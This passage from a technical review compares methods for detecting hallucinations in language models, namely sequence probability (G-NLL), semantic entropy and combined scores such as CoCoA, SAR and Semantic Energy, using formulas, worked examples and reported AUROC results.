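This puts questions in the same order as $1 - P(s^* \mid x)$, so the AUROC is the same. Information theorists know $M$ as the *min-entropy*. It belongs to the family of Rényi entropies,

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_s P(s \mid x)^\alpha,$$

in which $\alpha$ controls how much the likeliest outcomes dominate. The formula approaches ordinary entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and min-entropy as $\alpha$ grows without limit. Min-entropy is never higher than ordinary entropy. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 it is 0.69 nats, against 0.94.

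No program can search every sequence for the maximum, so Aichberger and colleagues take the maximum at each token instead:

$$\text{G-NLL}(x) = -\sum_i \ln \max_{t} P(t \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $t$ ranges over the vocabulary and $s_{<i}$ holds the tokens that greedy decoding has already picked. In the sotorasib example the likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so G-NLL is −ln 0.432, or 0.84.

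Greedy decoding can miss the most likely sequence, in which case G-NLL overstates the min-entropy. In the earlier example, greedy decoding finds a sequence with probability 0.30 and misses one with probability 0.36, so G-NLL is 1.20 and the min-entropy is 1.02. G-NLL never understates the min-entropy, because the greedy sequence can't be more probable than the most likely one.

G-NLL is a sum that is not normalised for length. When Aichberger and colleagues divided it by the number of tokens, AUROC fell in all 18 combinations of model, answer style and grading method. The drop averaged about 0.01 for short phrases and 0.07 for full sentences. They attribute it to nearly certain tokens diluting the uncertain ones in the average.

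### How many samples each measure needs

Aichberger and colleagues also argue that the likeliest sequence is easier to estimate than entropy. Their theorem gives a number of random samples that is enough to bring each estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, with a chance of failure no greater than $\delta$. If the samples come from the model's own distribution, the numbers are

$$N \ge \frac{1}{P_\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} \quad\text{for min-entropy}, \qquad N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \quad\text{for sequence entropy}.$$

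Here $P_\varepsilon$ is the combined probability of all sequences whose log-probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest log-probabilities that any sequence can have. The first bound holds because each draw misses these near-best sequences with probability $1-P_\varepsilon$, so all $N$ draws miss them with probability $(1-P_\varepsilon)^N$. The second bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity can differ from its true mean.

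For three strings with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an allowed error of 0.1 nats and a 5% chance of failure, six samples are enough to estimate the min-entropy, while the entropy bound is 478 samples. If log-probabilities range from −20 to 0, as they easily can for real answers, the entropy bound rises to about 74,000.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. Both sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, not how rarely the extreme ones occur. The usual normal approximation gives about 80 samples for the three strings. The second bound is for sequence entropy, whereas semantic entropy groups many sequences into a few meanings. A detector also only needs to rank questions correctly, which may take far less precision than 0.1 nats.

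The theorem is also about the number of random samples needed, and a greedy pass is not a random sample. If the most likely wording of a full sentence has a probability of 0.001 and every other wording is much less likely, the first bound requires about 3,000 samples. The case for a single greedy pass depends on experiments instead.

Aichberger and colleagues simulated 2,000 distributions over sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of 20. Each distribution covered 160,000 possible sequences, few enough to calculate min-entropy and sequence entropy exactly. Greedy decoding gave an accurate min-entropy with high probability, while estimates of sequence entropy still varied substantially after several samples. Real models choose from more than a hundred thousand tokens and write longer answers, so the simulation shows only that greedy decoding can estimate min-entropy accurately.

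They then tested real answers to TriviaQA questions. The log-probability of a greedy answer predicted errors much better than that of a randomly sampled one. *Beam search*, which keeps several partial sequences at each step and so often finds a more probable answer, did slightly better still. This is what one would expect if the most probable sequence is the right one to look for. When a model's provider fixes the temperature, users who cannot decode greedily have to use the log-probability of a sampled answer, which predicts errors less well.

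A wider test with beam search is less favourable. Across three datasets, Aichberger and colleagues replaced the greedy answer with one from a five-beam search, then graded that answer and computed the score from it. AUROC rose a little in nine of the 12 combinations that used short phrases, but on full sentences it fell for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.06. The fall may come partly from the change in the answers being graded, but a better search for the most likely sequence did not reliably improve detection.

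### The comparison on six models

The main experiment used six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP (elementary arithmetic problems) and NQ-Open (questions that people had typed into Google). Each model answered each question once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. Aichberger and colleagues graded the short phrases both by word overlap with the reference answer and with a judge model, and graded the full sentences with the judge model alone.

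The entropy measures used ten sampled answers per question, at whichever of three temperatures worked best on held-out questions. G-NLL used one greedy answer and had nothing to tune. Averaged over everything, its AUROC was 0.721, against 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, 0.703 for length-normalised semantic entropy and 0.677 for sequence entropy. The averages over the six models are:

| Answers and grading | Sequence entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL |
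|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Short phrases, judge model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Full sentences, judge model | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 combinations, and in five of them its lead over the best entropy measure was statistically significant. A system that refused to answer the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty would answer 72.9% of the rest correctly using G-NLL and 71.8% using discrete semantic entropy.

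On full sentences, G-NLL led for only three of the six models. The two base versions of Llama, where it led discrete semantic entropy by 0.05 and 0.08, raised its average considerably. For the three instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use, discrete semantic entropy averaged 0.61 and G-NLL 0.60. Neither figure is far above the 0.5 that random scores would get.

The advantage also depends on the dataset. Averaged over models and formats, G-NLL beat discrete semantic entropy by 0.72 to 0.69 on TriviaQA and by 0.77 to 0.76 on SVAMP, and the two tied at 0.67 on NQ-Open. The experiment is strong evidence that one greedy answer can do about as well as ten samples with a fraction of the computation, but much weaker evidence that sequence probability is the better measure.

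### Other tests on questions and answers

Before G-NLL was named, a similar score did worse than semantic entropy in a comparison by Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base Llama 2 models, against 0.61 for the negative log-probability of the response. The gap was smaller after training on human feedback, at 0.85 to 0.80. Semantic entropy did better even though the paper used the flawed 2023 formula for it. However, the paper defined the negative log-probability score for any generated response, not specifically the most likely one.

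In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy and a score they call Sequence NLL, but not G-NLL, on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Sequence NLL is the negative mean log-probability per token, so unlike G-NLL it is length-normalised. The AUROC of semantic entropy varied with the model, ranging on TriviaQA from 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B.

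The grading method can also bias the comparison. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that word-overlap grading tends to mark long answers wrong. Sequence probability rates long answers uncertain, so this shared bias can inflate its apparent accuracy. In the results of Aichberger and colleagues, G-NLL's lead over discrete semantic entropy on short phrases fell from 0.019 with word-overlap grading to about 0.010 with the judge model, which is the fairer method.

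Changing the judge can also change a method's measured performance. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), including Aichberger, tested this in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. With a single judge model, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance on one dataset and model could reach 0.04, nearly three times the overall difference of 0.014 between G-NLL and discrete semantic entropy. Averaging over many combinations of dataset and model reduces this kind of random noise, but not a bias that a single judge introduces in all of them.

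Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore averaged over several judges and prompts, and counted how often each of 14 uncertainty methods finished in the top three on question answering. Length-normalised semantic entropy did so in 56% of cases and G-NLL in 38%. When they picked the grading that most favoured each method, G-NLL rose to 69% and length-normalised semantic entropy to 67%. A researcher could make either one look best by choosing how to grade. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task, and note that G-NLL did well on longer outputs in coding tasks.

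Sequence probability is worse at detecting hallucinations in long prose. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that maximum sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-2-7B-Chat on PreciseWikiQA, where answers are short. The AUROC was 0.56 on LongWiki, where answers are long, and 0.53 on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents. Using only the number of tokens in each RAGTruth answer gave 0.60.

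### The target or the estimator

G-NLL does not measure whether a model's other likely answers mean the same as its top answer, as two imaginary models from Kuhn and colleagues show. Asked for the capital of France, both give the string "Paris" a probability of 0.5, so G-NLL is 0.69 for both. The second answer, with probability 0.4, is "Rome" for one model and "It's Paris" for the other. Semantic entropy, which was designed to separate these two cases, is 0.94 for the first model and 0.33 for the second.

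Paraphrase can even make G-NLL rank questions in the wrong order of uncertainty. If a model puts all its probability on one answer but spreads it evenly over ten wordings, its G-NLL is ln 10, or 2.30. If another model splits its probability evenly between two cities and always names each in the same words, its G-NLL is only ln 2, or 0.69, even though it is less certain of the answer.

Short answers leave little room for such variety, which may explain why G-NLL does so well on them. Full sentences leave more room, yet G-NLL lost only about as much accuracy as discrete semantic entropy when answers changed from short phrases to full sentences. With the judge model grading, both fell by about 0.10, and sequence entropy fell by 0.13. Full sentences are also harder to sort by meaning, and clustering errors may have hurt semantic entropy about as much as paraphrase hurt G-NLL.

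The zero-one score has a version that ignores paraphrase. *Maximum cluster probability* is the probability of the likeliest meaning, and the matching uncertainty is

$$1 - \max_c P(c \mid x).$$

For a user who cares only whether the meaning is right, Wang and Holmes derive a measure based on the probability of the most likely meaning. This measure does separate the two models in the Paris example. Aichberger and colleagues also define it but leave testing it to later work. They suggest that G-NLL may correlate with it but have not checked how closely. Nobody knows how to decode the most likely meaning in one pass, so estimating its probability takes several samples and a clustering step, which loses G-NLL's saving in computation.

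Nakkiran and colleagues provide some evidence about this fourth measure. The confidence they tested, the share of samples in the largest group, is an estimate of maximum cluster probability. For the base models in which this confidence was well calibrated, one minus the confidence is close to the actual error rate. However, their study measured calibration and did not compare how well this confidence, semantic entropy and G-NLL rank the same answers.

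Without that comparison, the lead of 0.014 is hard to interpret, because G-NLL differs from discrete semantic entropy in three ways. It uses the zero-one score instead of the logarithmic one, sequences instead of meanings, and a greedy pass instead of ten random samples. If the scoring rule explains the lead, maximum cluster probability should beat semantic entropy when both use the same ten samples. If the greedy pass explains it, changing the scoring rule should make little difference, and semantic entropy should catch up as the number of samples grows.

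Researchers from both camps ran a version of the second test in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors also include Yarin Gal, who helped to develop semantic entropy. A function call is a line of code that a language model writes to make another program act, for instance to transfer money or delete data. Across eight models of up to 12 billion parameters, G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.76 on four kinds of request combined, against 0.72 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for sequence entropy.

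Function calls can vary much less than ordinary prose. Ye and colleagues found an average token probability of 0.97 for function calls, compared with 0.71 for questions from Google users, and ten samples formed an average of 3.4 clusters, compared with 6.4. In one wrong call, a model searching for a sculpture by Rodin added the year 1882, which the correct call did not contain. All the sampled calls meant the same as the wrong one, so comparing their meanings did not reveal the error. But the greedy call had a few tokens with a probability below 1, including one tied to the mistake, and these raised G-NLL.

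Some of semantic entropy's deficit came from how the samples were grouped. Ye and colleagues first put two calls in the same cluster only if their text matched exactly, because the usual entailment judge did badly on code. When they compared the structure of the calls instead, so that the order of the arguments no longer mattered, semantic entropy rose to 0.74. They also restricted G-NLL to tokens that affect what a call does, such as the function's name and the values passed to it. This raised its average to 0.78, though they found no systematic gain in a statistical test across models.

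Sampling accounted for more of the deficit. With 30 samples instead of ten, the improved semantic entropy matched or slightly beat ordinary G-NLL on requests that the available functions could satisfy. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 had a similar effect, but it also changes the distribution being measured. Adding samples changes only the estimate, so the estimator explains at least part of G-NLL's lead on these requests. Semantic entropy stayed clearly behind when the test included requests that no available function could satisfy. Using 30 samples also multiplied the computation needed to generate answers by 30.

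## The case for combining meanings with token probabilities

Sequence probability and semantic entropy fail on different questions. G-NLL can be high because an answer has many paraphrases, even if the model gives that answer consistently. Semantic entropy is zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Several research groups therefore combine the two kinds of measure, comparing meanings to identify answers that are improbable only because they have many paraphrases, and using token probabilities to look for errors that every sample shares. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), for example, records token log-probabilities alongside semantic entropy because a model can be consistently wrong and still assign a low probability to its own output.

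This conflicts with an assumption behind semantic entropy. If a model puts all its probability on one meaning, its sequence entropy is all wording entropy. Token probabilities can then help find errors only if wording entropy carries information about those errors.

### Multiplying the two signals

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, build on the same decision theory as Wang and Holmes. They start from the cost of giving the answer $y$ when $y'$ is correct, and average it over answers $y'$ drawn from the model. If every different string costs 1, the average is one minus the probability of $y$. If the cost is the difference in meaning between $y$ and $y'$, the average measures how far the model's other answers depart from $y$. CoCoA multiplies that difference in meaning by the answer's own uncertainty:

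$$U(y^* \mid x) = u(y^* \mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - s(y^*, y^{(i)})\big).$$

Here $y^*$ is the answer the user receives, $u$ is its uncertainty (for instance its negative log-probability), and $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$ are the other samples. The function $s$ scores the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1. For $s$, Vashurin and colleagues used a small language model trained to rate pairs of sentences.

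Suppose the greedy answer to the sotorasib question is "KRAS G12C", with a negative log-probability of 0.84. Of ten samples, six agree with it, three say KRAS G12D and one says EGFR. If the similarities to the greedy answer are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean dissimilarity is (3 × 0.5 + 0.9)/10, or 0.24, and CoCoA is 0.84 × 0.24 = 0.20. The table compares this with two earlier examples, using made-up but plausible similarities:

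| Model's answers | Negative log-probability | Mean dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotorasib, split six, three and one | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| One city in ten equally likely wordings | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Two equally likely cities, one wording each | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

G-NLL ranks the city with ten wordings as the most uncertain of the three, and CoCoA ranks it as the least.

CoCoA also scores a particular answer, whereas semantic entropy scores the question. If the model had answered "EGFR" and the ten samples had not changed, semantic entropy would still be 0.90, but the mean dissimilarity would rise from 0.24 to 0.81. This seems to matter in practice, because detection got worse when Vashurin and colleagues averaged dissimilarity over all pairs of samples instead of comparing the samples with $y^*$.

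CoCoA can miss repeated errors because it is a product, which is small whenever either factor is small. If every sample has a similarity of exactly 1 to the answer, CoCoA is zero, just as semantic entropy is. Similarity scores are rarely exactly 1, so CoCoA can usually still rank questions on which the samples agree. With a mean dissimilarity of 0.02, an answer with a negative log-probability of 0.1 scores 0.002 and one with 3.0 scores 0.06. But even the answer at 0.06 scores well below the sotorasib answer. CoCoA is therefore better suited to removing false alarms than to finding errors that the comparison of meanings missed.

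Adding the two signals would let a high value of either one flag an answer. Vashurin and colleagues found that a sum did worse than the product, but their result doesn't rule out a sum that puts both terms on the same scale. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, while the negative log-probability of a long answer can be 10 or more, so a plain sum mostly reproduces sequence probability.

Decision theory supports each of CoCoA's factors separately better than it supports their product, which is justified mainly by how well it works. CoCoA follows from a loss function that depends on how likely the model was to write its answer, but telling someone G12D when the truth is G12C is equally harmful however likely the model was to write G12D.

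Vashurin and colleagues tested it on base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families. They used the *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 0 for a system that refuses answers at random and 1 for one that refuses the worst answers first. These are averages over the three models:

| Method | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
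| Probability of the greedy answer | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Mean dissimilarity alone | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| CoCoA (both multiplied) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

CoCoA did best on all three tasks. On question answering, about three quarters of its improvement over semantic entropy came from comparing the greedy answer with the samples, and the remaining 0.02 came from multiplying by the answer's uncertainty, which is based on token probabilities. Combining the two helped far more in translation, where CoCoA beat the better of its two components by 0.10.

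The method needs both token probabilities and repeated samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it may take too much computation where users need a fast reply. Vashurin and colleagues offer a version that takes less computation, CoCoA Light, in which a small network predicts the mean dissimilarity from the model's internal state during a single greedy answer. The network is trained on the model's own samples and needs no labelled errors. On question answering, this version averaged 0.48, which is 0.01 less than the full version.

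### Weighting tokens and samples by relevance

Length normalisation can let filler tokens hide a doubtful fact. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by giving more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. For example, a model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume might reply "density of an object". Only "density" answers the question, but "of" can contribute most of the measured uncertainty if the model gave it a low probability.

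Their method, SAR, deletes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. It rescales these changes into weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and the token-level score of an answer $s$ is

$$\text{TokenSAR}(s) = -\sum_i w_i \ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

In the earlier twenty-token sentence, the doubtful fact had a probability of 0.3 and each filler token 0.99. Giving the fact a weight of 0.8 raises the score from 0.07 under length normalisation to 0.8 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.97. The sentence now correctly ranks as less certain than the five-token answer, which scores 0.105 under any weights.

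SAR then compares whole answers. For each sampled answer, it takes the answer's own probability and adds the probabilities of the other samples, weighted by their similarity to that answer. It then averages the negative logarithms of these totals. This resembles semantic entropy without firm boundaries between clusters, since a near-paraphrase contributes most of its probability and an unrelated answer contributes little. Duan and colleagues also multiplied the other samples' contributions by 1,000, so an answer's own probability often has little effect on its score.

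In tests on four instruction-tuned models of 13 to 33 billion parameters, SAR averaged an AUROC of 0.724 on trivia and science questions, against 0.653 for the 2023 version of semantic entropy. Most of the gain came from comparing answers, which reached 0.727 on its own. Weighting the tokens alone reached 0.678, about the same as unweighted sequence entropy (0.675). Combining the two steps helped more on OPT-30B, an older base model, where each alone reached 0.723 on CoQA and both together reached 0.748.

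These tests graded answers by word overlap, which can favour scores that depend on length. In the later comparison by Vashurin and colleagues, SAR and the probability of the greedy answer both averaged 0.45 on question answering. SAR did better on translation and worse on summarisation.

### Using the scores behind the probabilities

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to recover information that probabilities leave out. Before a model assigns probabilities, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits $z$ into probabilities by

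$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two tokens with logits of 20 and 18 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 12 and 10. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits matters because logits tend to be higher on material that resembles the training data. A model could then assign a high probability to one answer because the fact appeared many times in its training data, and to another only because the alternatives had even lower logits.

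Semantic Energy clusters $n$ samples by meaning, averages the logits of the chosen tokens in each answer, and gives the cluster $C$ the score

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in C}\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{i=1}^{T_s} z(s_i),$$

where $T_s$ is the number of tokens in $s$ and a lower score indicates less uncertainty. If all ten samples fall in one cluster with an average logit of 20, the score is −20. If only six do, it is −12. The score therefore depends both on how many samples share a meaning and on the size of their logits.

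Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy on Qwen3-8B and a 21-billion-parameter ERNIE model from Baidu, using Chinese questions and English trivia. On the full sets, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. When all the samples for a question formed one cluster, 14% to 44% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and dataset. Semantic entropy gives all these answers a score of zero, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5, whereas Semantic Energy reached 0.59 to 0.67.

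This shows that the model's internal scores contain some information about errors that the clusters don't. Ma and colleagues did not report a comparison with sequence probability on those questions, so the result doesn't show that logits are better than ordinary token probabilities. They also concede that training does not directly control the size of the logits, which behave like a measure of familiarity only because of indirect constraints such as how the network was initialised. Users of most commercial models cannot see logits.

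### A test on seven datasets

Urja Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested combinations on commercial models in *From Tokens to Semantics*. They compared 13 methods using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, usually with ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. Five of the seven datasets were public, including questions on finance and law from AA-Omniscience, ambiguous trivia (AmbigQA), questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD) and images of handwritten cheques. The team wrote the other two, one with summaries of invented financial news and one with questions about long regulatory documents.

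Five of the methods used only the meanings of the answers. Standard semantic entropy was one. Another, *von Neumann entropy*, avoids clusters by applying the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the samples. It therefore registers slight differences that a cluster would erase. *TopK* used only token probabilities. For each sample $i$ it takes the average entropy $H_i$ over the $k$ likeliest candidates at each token, and the average log-probability $\bar\ell_i$ of the tokens chosen:

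$$U_{\text{TopK}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar\ell_i).$$

The remaining methods were two versions of CoCoA and two kinds of trained classifier. *Gated* classifiers use a meaning-based score when there are several clusters and token features when there is only one. *Stacked* classifiers use both for every question.

The share of hallucinated answers whose samples all fell in one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries. Standard semantic entropy is zero for all of these answers. Some of them are consistent errors, which Farquhar and colleagues did not intend their method to catch, but someone using semantic entropy to decide which answers to check would still miss them.

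These are the AUROCs on GPT-5.4, with the sequence-probability version of CoCoA and the Stacked version that had the highest average:

| Dataset | Examples | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 200 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| AmbigQA | 198 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 199 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
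| SQuAD | 200 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Financial summaries | 171 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Long documents | 30 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Cheques (20 samples) | 154 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Standard semantic entropy did no better than guessing on four of the seven datasets. Both combinations did much better, but TopK, which doesn't compare meanings, had a slightly higher average than either.

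For GPT-5.4, the interface returned only one candidate for each token, so $H_i$ is zero and TopK depends only on the variance of $\bar\ell_i$ across samples. Ten identical strings would normally have the same log-probability, and so a variance of zero. TopK therefore mostly measures whether the samples differ in their text and how much the model's confidence varies among them. This is still a comparison between samples, not a measure of the model's doubt about one answer. Having only one candidate per token may also have reduced TopK's performance. On the finance and law questions with GPT-4.1-mini, going from one candidate to three raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72.

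Across the 26 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison, Stacked classifiers had or tied for the highest AUROC in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated classifiers in three and meaning-based scores in one. This count favours Stacked somewhat, since it had three versions and TopK had only one. On every dataset, the 95% confidence interval of the leading method overlapped that of at least one other method. On finance and law with GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, the interval was 0.67 to 0.82 for the best Stacked classifier and 0.66 to 0.81 for TopK. The datasets, with 30 to 200 examples each, are large enough to show that standard semantic entropy did badly on several of them, but too small to establish which of the better methods is best.

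The Stacked classifiers also learn from labelled errors in the same dataset. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to avoid this because such a detector may fail on unfamiliar questions. Pawar and colleagues did not test their classifiers on unseen datasets, and some of what the classifiers learned may be specific to the task. On SQuAD, for example, where correct answers are short extracts from a passage, response length was the most informative feature.

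Combining token information with sampled meanings may be unnecessary if labelled errors are available. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) studied HaMI, a trained detector that scales an answer's hidden states according to the share of samples that agree with it. They proved that this scaling lowers the scores of both right and wrong answers, so it widens the average gap between the two only if the data contain enough right answers. Their own detector reads the hidden states of a single answer and takes the strongest value of each learned feature across its tokens. It needs no further samples and was competitive with HaMI on five benchmarks.

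### Whether wording carries information about errors

Semantic entropy assumes that wording entropy carries no information about error. This can be tested on questions whose samples all have the same meaning. Their measured distribution over meanings is identical, so under this assumption token uncertainty should not separate right answers from wrong ones. Pawar and colleagues found that the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for the others on six of the seven datasets, all except SQuAD. The separation was far from complete, since between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for the others. With an uninformative score, about half would.

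This appears to contradict the assumption, but the test works only if answers in the same cluster mean the same thing, and here they may not. Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by vector similarity rather than entailment. They converted each answer into a vector and put two answers in the same cluster if the cosine similarity of their vectors reached a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95. Two answers that differ only in a year or a digit can have very similar vectors. For example, the correct answer to one of the finance questions is 15 December 2022, and a hallucinated response gave 15 December 2021.

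Suppose that six of ten samples give 2022 and four give 2021. If $F$ is the true meaning and $C$ is a coarser cluster that contains both dates, the chain rule gives

$$H(F \mid x) = H(C \mid x) + H(F \mid C, x).$$

The true semantic entropy is 0.67 nats. The merged cluster has an entropy of zero, so all 0.67 nats move into the second term, and anyone who trusts the clusters will mistake them for wording entropy. If a token score rises because the model is unsure of the last digit, it has recovered a difference in meaning that the clustering lost. That would be an argument for better clusters, but it would not undermine the assumption about wording.

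The financial summaries look like a case of this kind. Ten summaries of one passage share most of their content, so they could easily pass the 0.90 threshold even when one of them credits a company with its rival's revenue. Von Neumann entropy uses the same similarities without a threshold or token probabilities, and it raised the AUROC on GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75. On the cheques, where one misread digit changes the amount, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.77. Clustering had therefore discarded useful differences between the samples. But vectors also shift a little when only the wording changes, so these gains could reflect wording as well as facts.

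The finance and law questions fit this explanation less well. When Pawar and colleagues varied the clustering threshold from 0.80 to 0.98 with GPT-4.1-mini, the best meaning-based score on those questions never exceeded 0.54, while TopK reached 0.74. But even a threshold of 0.98 may be too loose to separate two dates that differ by one digit.

Token probabilities could also reveal a meaning that the samples missed. If a model gives 2021 with probability 0.9 and 2022 with probability 0.1, all ten samples will say 2021 about 35% of the time. The measured semantic entropy is then zero, although the true value is 0.33, but the probability of 0.9 on the last digit still indicates uncertainty. Drawing more samples would also help, as it did for some of the function calls that Ye and colleagues tested.

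To isolate the effect of wording, an experiment would need many samples per question and clusters that separate answers with different years, names or amounts. It would then compare right and wrong answers among questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning. If the wrong answers had higher wording entropy, semantic entropy would be discarding useful information even when the clusters were correct. None of these studies made that comparison.

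## The case that disagreement between samples is the wrong signal

Semantic entropy and most of the combined scores assume that a model whose answers vary is more likely to be wrong. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods amount to unsupervised clustering. A clustering program can find tight groups of data points without identifying what the groups correspond to in the world. They argue that these methods similarly measure whether a model's answers are consistent, and a consistent answer can be false. They extend the objection to *P*(True), because a model that judges its own answer also has no outside facts to check it against.

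They add that the methods differ on which questions are uncertain. On the science dataset QASC, they compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Their overlap figures imply that only about 15% of the questions in semantic entropy's group were also in *P*(True)'s, when chance would give 10%. The two scores do not measure the same thing, but one of them could still be a good guide to errors. That depends on how often consistent answers are wrong or inconsistent ones are right.

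### When spread should track error

Suppose that the probability a model gives to each meaning equals the chance that the meaning is right. The most likely meaning is then wrong with a probability of one minus its own. Since min-entropy never exceeds entropy, semantic entropy limits how large that can be:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - \max_c P(c \mid x) \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{SE}(x)}.$$

A semantic entropy of 0.33 would mean an error rate of at most 28%, and zero would mean no errors, so agreement between samples from a model like this is good evidence that the answer is true.

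A theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues helps explain why base models come close to this condition. A model can be altered by multiplying the probability of every wording of its most likely meaning by a factor that depends only on its confidence in that meaning, then rescaling. They proved that the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such alteration would lower its average loss, which is the negative log-probability it gives to the reference answers. For the model described earlier, which was 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, a factor of 0.64 would lower its confidence to 60% and reduce its loss by about 0.02 nats per question.

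The idea that training finds every easy reduction in loss of this kind is a conjecture that the theorem does not prove, though the good calibration of base models supports it. Training on preferences between answers does not minimise this loss, so the theorem gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, meaning that their samples agreed more often than their accuracy justified.

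Step-by-step reasoning can have the opposite effect. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering grade-school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Each problem has one correct answer, so the disagreement came from errors in individual chains of reasoning. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on competition-level ones, so no single correction would fix both.

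Even a well-calibrated base model is calibrated to text like its training data, which may be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory not to hold on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions. If most writing on a subject repeats a false belief, a model that predicts that writing well will state the belief with confidence.

A perfectly calibrated model would also make some confident errors. Suppose it answers 800 questions with 95% confidence and 200 with 50% confidence. It would get 40 of the 800 and 100 of the 200 wrong, so 29% of its errors would come with 95% confidence. So a high proportion of confident errors doesn't by itself show that spread no longer predicts error. Critics would have to show that confident answers are wrong more often than the confidence implies.

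### Agreement without truth

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it knows the right answer. They counted a model as knowing an answer if all six of its responses matched the reference exactly, one generated with greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They then asked the same question after a different preamble. In one preamble, the user asks for help with the tricky parts of a big school project. Another describes two students who only need to pass a test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

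When the greedy answer was now wrong, they measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the certain side of the threshold.

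In one of these errors, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named Alexander as the writer of the song "The Climb", but after the school-project preamble it named Miley Cyrus, who sang it. The semantic entropy was effectively zero, although the first token had a probability of only 0.42. Here the token probability indicated some uncertainty that the spread of meanings did not. Researchers who combine the two measures hope to exploit this difference.

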